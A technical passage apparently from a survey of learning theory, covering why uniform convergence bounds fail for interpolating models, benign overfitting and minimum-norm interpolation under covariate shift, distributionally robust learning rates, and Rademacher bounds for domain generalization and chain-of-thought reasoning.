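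Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label, and D Gaussian noise coordinates whose squares sum to about 32. One step of gradient descent from zero sets the weight vector to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

Let the score of an example be the classifier's output times the true label, so that a positive score means a correct classification. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the test error is about 0.004%. On a training example, the noise also matches its own contribution to the weights, which adds 32 to the score.

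Reversing the sign of the noise in a training example changes the score to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier misclassifies it. A sample with all its noise reversed is exactly as likely as the original, so a uniform bound must also hold for it. On that sample the classifier's error is 1, while its test error is almost zero.

The same trick shows that localization does not help. Suppose we draw random signs for a sample, reverse the noise in the examples with sign +1, and train on the result. On the original sample, this classifier is wrong exactly where the sign is +1, so the average of the sign times the 0-1 loss is about 1/2. Its test error is still about 0.004%, so it lies in a ball of radius about 0.00004 around the perfect classifier. The local complexity is therefore about 1/2 even for a ball this small, and the fixed point r* cannot be below about 1/2.

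Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Moving every training point to the other sphere and changing its label gives a new sample with the same distribution as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in this new sample, although its test error fell like 1/√n.

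"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" evaluates existing bounds for five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5 because they depend on weight norms, which increased with the sample size. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

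Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies to bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. They note that it might not apply to a truly one-sided bound, but that making existing tools one-sided is difficult. They also do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

With noisy labels, a one-sided bound over a ball fails too. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and the learner returns an *interpolator*, a predictor that fits every training label exactly. The interpolator has zero training risk and h_P has a training risk of about σ², so the interpolator's average excess loss on the sample is about −σ², while its expected excess loss is at least zero. Any ball that contains the interpolator therefore has a gap of at least about σ² and a local complexity of at least about σ²/2, however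 large the sample.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) avoids both problems by taking the supremum only over interpolators with a small norm. A classifier that misclassifies a noise-reversed sample does not interpolate that sample, so the supremum for that sample excludes the classifier. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, this restriction is enough to explain *benign overfitting*, in which an interpolator fits noisy labels but its excess risk still goes to zero. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) extends the guarantee to predictors with different norms and training errors at the same time, including every ridge solution between strong regularization and interpolation.

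*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether benign overfitting occurs can depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian, even for well-studied interpolators. In *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026), Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues prove risk bounds for several kinds of distribution by splitting the feature space into parts, and suggest that the same split could sharpen uniform convergence arguments.

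Nagarajan and Kolter suggest instead exploring *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much a predictor changes when one training example changes. But interpolators can be unstable. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026), replacing one example can change an interpolator noticeably, but mostly in directions that add little to the average error.

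### Interpolators under covariate shift

Most results on interpolators under shift come from analysing one estimator directly rather than taking a supremum over a class. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study linear regression with more features than examples. Their estimator is the shortest weight vector that fits every training label.

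They assume that the feature covariances under P and Q have the same principal directions, with variances λᵢ in training and λ̃ᵢ in testing. If the first k directions carry most of the variation and the remaining ones are numerous enough, the noise adds at most a constant times σ² multiplied by

(1/n) Σ_{i≤k} λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ + n Σ_{i>k} λ̃ᵢλᵢ / (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)².

The first term is the trace formula for ordinary least squares, restricted to the k main directions. The second is the error from fitting noise with the minor directions.

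For example, let n = 1,000 and k = 10, with a million minor directions of equal variance. Without shift, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001. If the minor directions have 100 times as much variance in the test distribution, the second term rises to 0.1 and dominates. With 100 million minor directions, the same shift would raise the second term only to 0.001. More features can therefore make an interpolator less sensitive to this kind of shift.

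As in ordinary linear regression, density ratios are a poor measure of the shift's effect. If the inputs are Gaussian and the shift increases the variance in each of the million minor directions by 1%, the second term also grows by only 1%, but 1 + χ² is about e⁵⁰.

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift *beneficial* if it lowers the interpolator's test error and *malignant* if it raises it. In their experiments on real images, blurring was beneficial and added noise was malignant. They saw similar patterns in neural networks when the input dimension exceeded the number of training examples.

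A fast rate may require a different estimator. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that ridge regression does about as well as it would without shift if certain measures of the shift stay bounded. If the test inputs vary substantially in the minor directions, its excess risk can be at least of order 1/√n. A localized analysis cannot give ridge regression a fast rate in these cases, because its actual excess risk shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which uses only the main directions, reaches 1/n in the same cases if the true signal lies mostly in those directions.

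*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) shows that interpolation can also fail when one direction of the inputs, the *spike*, has much more variance than the others. If the label depends on the spike differently in training and testing, a large enough spike makes the error grow without limit. The paper classes this as covariate shift, although the labelling rule changes. Interpolation can still be benign with a misspecified training model if the test data are well-specified and the dependence on the spike stays the same.

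*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) studies which changes to the covariance matrix preserve benign overfitting. In one example, two sequences of matrices are close in the usual matrix norm, but the error from noise vanishes for one and approaches 0.17σ² for the other. Conversely, changing the covariance in k directions, by any amount, changes the variance term by at most 3k/n. These results compare two learning problems with different covariances, so they do not directly cover training with one covariance and testing with the other.

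Results are also mixed when an interpolator is fitted to pooled training and test data. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) finds that a larger covariate shift improves the interpolator in some cases and harms it in others. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) identifies only two earlier articles on how ridge regression on random features, a simple model of a wide network, performs under shift.

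### When the test distribution is unknown

A learner may have no data from Q and only a limit on how far Q is from P. *Distributionally robust learning* minimizes the largest risk under any distribution within that limit:

R_rob(h) = sup{R_Q(h) : D_k(Q‖P) ≤ τ}.

Here D_k is a family of divergences with k > 1, and D₂ is half the chi-squared divergence. For a given τ, a smaller k allows more extreme shifts. Let k* = k/(k − 1), which is 2 for the chi-squared case. The worst-case risk also equals

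min over η of { c·(E_P[(ℓ(h, z) − η)₊^(k*)])^(1/k*) + η },

where c depends only on k and τ, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The learner is therefore minimizing a high moment of the losses above a threshold η.

Zhou and Liu (2026), in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning*, bound the excess worst-case risk by a term of order n^(−1/(2k*)). Their proof applies global Rademacher complexity to the powers inside the expectation, which gives the usual 1/√n rate, and then takes the k*-th root, which slows it.

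An earlier bound converges faster than Zhou and Liu's. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) uses covering numbers to prove a rate of n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor. For n = 100,000 and k* = 2, this rate is about 0.003, compared with 0.056 for Zhou and Liu's. For k* = 3, the rates are about 0.022 and 0.15, respectively.

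Zhou and Liu's approach has the advantage of covering classes with infinite covering numbers in the largest-difference metric, such as the classifiers that predict 1 inside an interval and 0 outside. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some input, so no finite set approximates them all at every input.

Duchi and Namkoong prove a lower bound that matches their rate up to logarithmic factors, so localization cannot improve the rate without further assumptions. Rare examples with large losses can strongly affect the worst-case risk, and a sample may contain few of them.

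One possible assumption is a variance condition for the worst-case problem. Another dual formula writes the worst-case risk as an ordinary expected loss under P, minimized over η and a scale, which the learner chooses along with the hypothesis. Theorem 3.3 could apply to this transformed loss if a small excess worst-case risk implied a small variance of the excess transformed loss, and if the scale stayed away from zero so that the loss remained bounded. Duchi and Namkoong left the Rademacher and localized versions open, and Zhou and Liu provide the global Rademacher version.

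Duchi and Namkoong's earlier work on variance-based regularization uses local complexity, but for a different purpose. Their method minimizes the largest risk over reweightings of the training sample within a chi-squared radius of τ/n, where the divergence is defined with a factor of 1/2. For bounded losses with enough variance, this largest risk equals the average loss plus a penalty of √(2τV̂/n), where V̂ is the variance of the losses on the sample. The penalty favours hypotheses whose losses vary less across the sample, and the problem is convex whenever the loss is.

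The localized theorem requires the radius τ/n to be at least 144r* plus a term that shrinks at nearly the rate 1/n. For r* = 0.0001, n = 100,000, losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the smallest allowed radius is about 0.034. This covers reweightings with χ² up to about 0.07, but the shift in the earlier example with constant predictions has χ² = 4.3. The required radius also shrinks as n grows, so the theorem accounts for sampling error under P but not for a fixed shift.

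Duchi and Namkoong's method, like the variance-dependent one of Xu and Zeevi, can beat ERM for that purpose. They construct a median-estimation problem in which, for n ≥ 20, ERM has an excess risk of at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. Their method has an excess risk of at most 45 log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. Since 45 log n/n is smaller than 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000, constants matter here as well.

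### Two recent bounds that remain global

Two papers from November 2026 bound the error under shift with global Rademacher complexity. Each would need additional assumptions to reach a fast rate.

**Domain generalization.** The learner has n examples from each of m training distributions, called *domains*, and must predict well on new domains from the same population. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, sum two complexity terms, one for variation between domains and one for variation between examples. They use the bounded-differences inequality at both levels, which gives confidence terms of order 1/√m and 1/√n.

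The domain-level term also depends on the learned representation. It is smaller when the domains look more alike in that representation and when the representation space has a larger lower bound K on its curvature. By their concentration inequality, the term is

2√((C − 1) log(2/δ)/(mK)),

where C is the largest value of 1 + χ² for any domain relative to the average domain. With C = 2, K = 1 and 95% confidence, it is about 2.2 for three training domains, the usual number in their experiments. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,500 domains.

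The analysis lacks a domain-level variance condition, namely that the variance of a hypothesis's excess risk across domains is at most a constant times its average excess risk. This condition holds if one hypothesis is best in every domain, because excess risks are then bounded and never negative. Wang and colleagues already assume that all domains share a labelling rule, so it would be enough for the class to contain that rule. A variance-based inequality could then replace the bounded-differences inequality and give a domain-level confidence term of order 1/m, though this would still be large with only three domains.

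**Chain-of-thought reasoning.** A language model that reasons in steps can solve a task it has never seen as a whole if it has learned each step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) bounds the risk of the final answer by the sum of the step risks, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of tokens per step but not with the number of steps T.

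With T steps and n training examples per step, bounding each step separately would give a bound on the total estimation error that grows linearly in T. Because the same predictor handles every step, a single bound can use all nT examples, which reduces the bound on the total to order √(T/n).

Localization could further reduce the bound on the summed step risks. For a class with d parameters, the global bound is of order √(dT/n). If the combined sample satisfied a variance condition, the average excess risk per step would be of order d/(nT). The sum over T steps would then be of order d/n, so the estimation error would no longer grow with the number of steps. For d = 10, T = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound would fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

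Localization requires either this variance condition or a predictor in the class whose step risk is close to zero. Without either, √(T/n) can be the true rate. Liang and colleagues construct a class of two predictors in which the best step risk stays at a constant level and the expected excess risk of ERM is at least of order √(T/n) for T ≤ n.

The training examples for each step may also come from a different distribution than the steps of the final task. This adds a form of discrepancy for each step, taken over the whole class of predictors. Localizing it, as in the earlier discrepancy bounds, would require some predictor in the class to be accurate at each step under both distributions.
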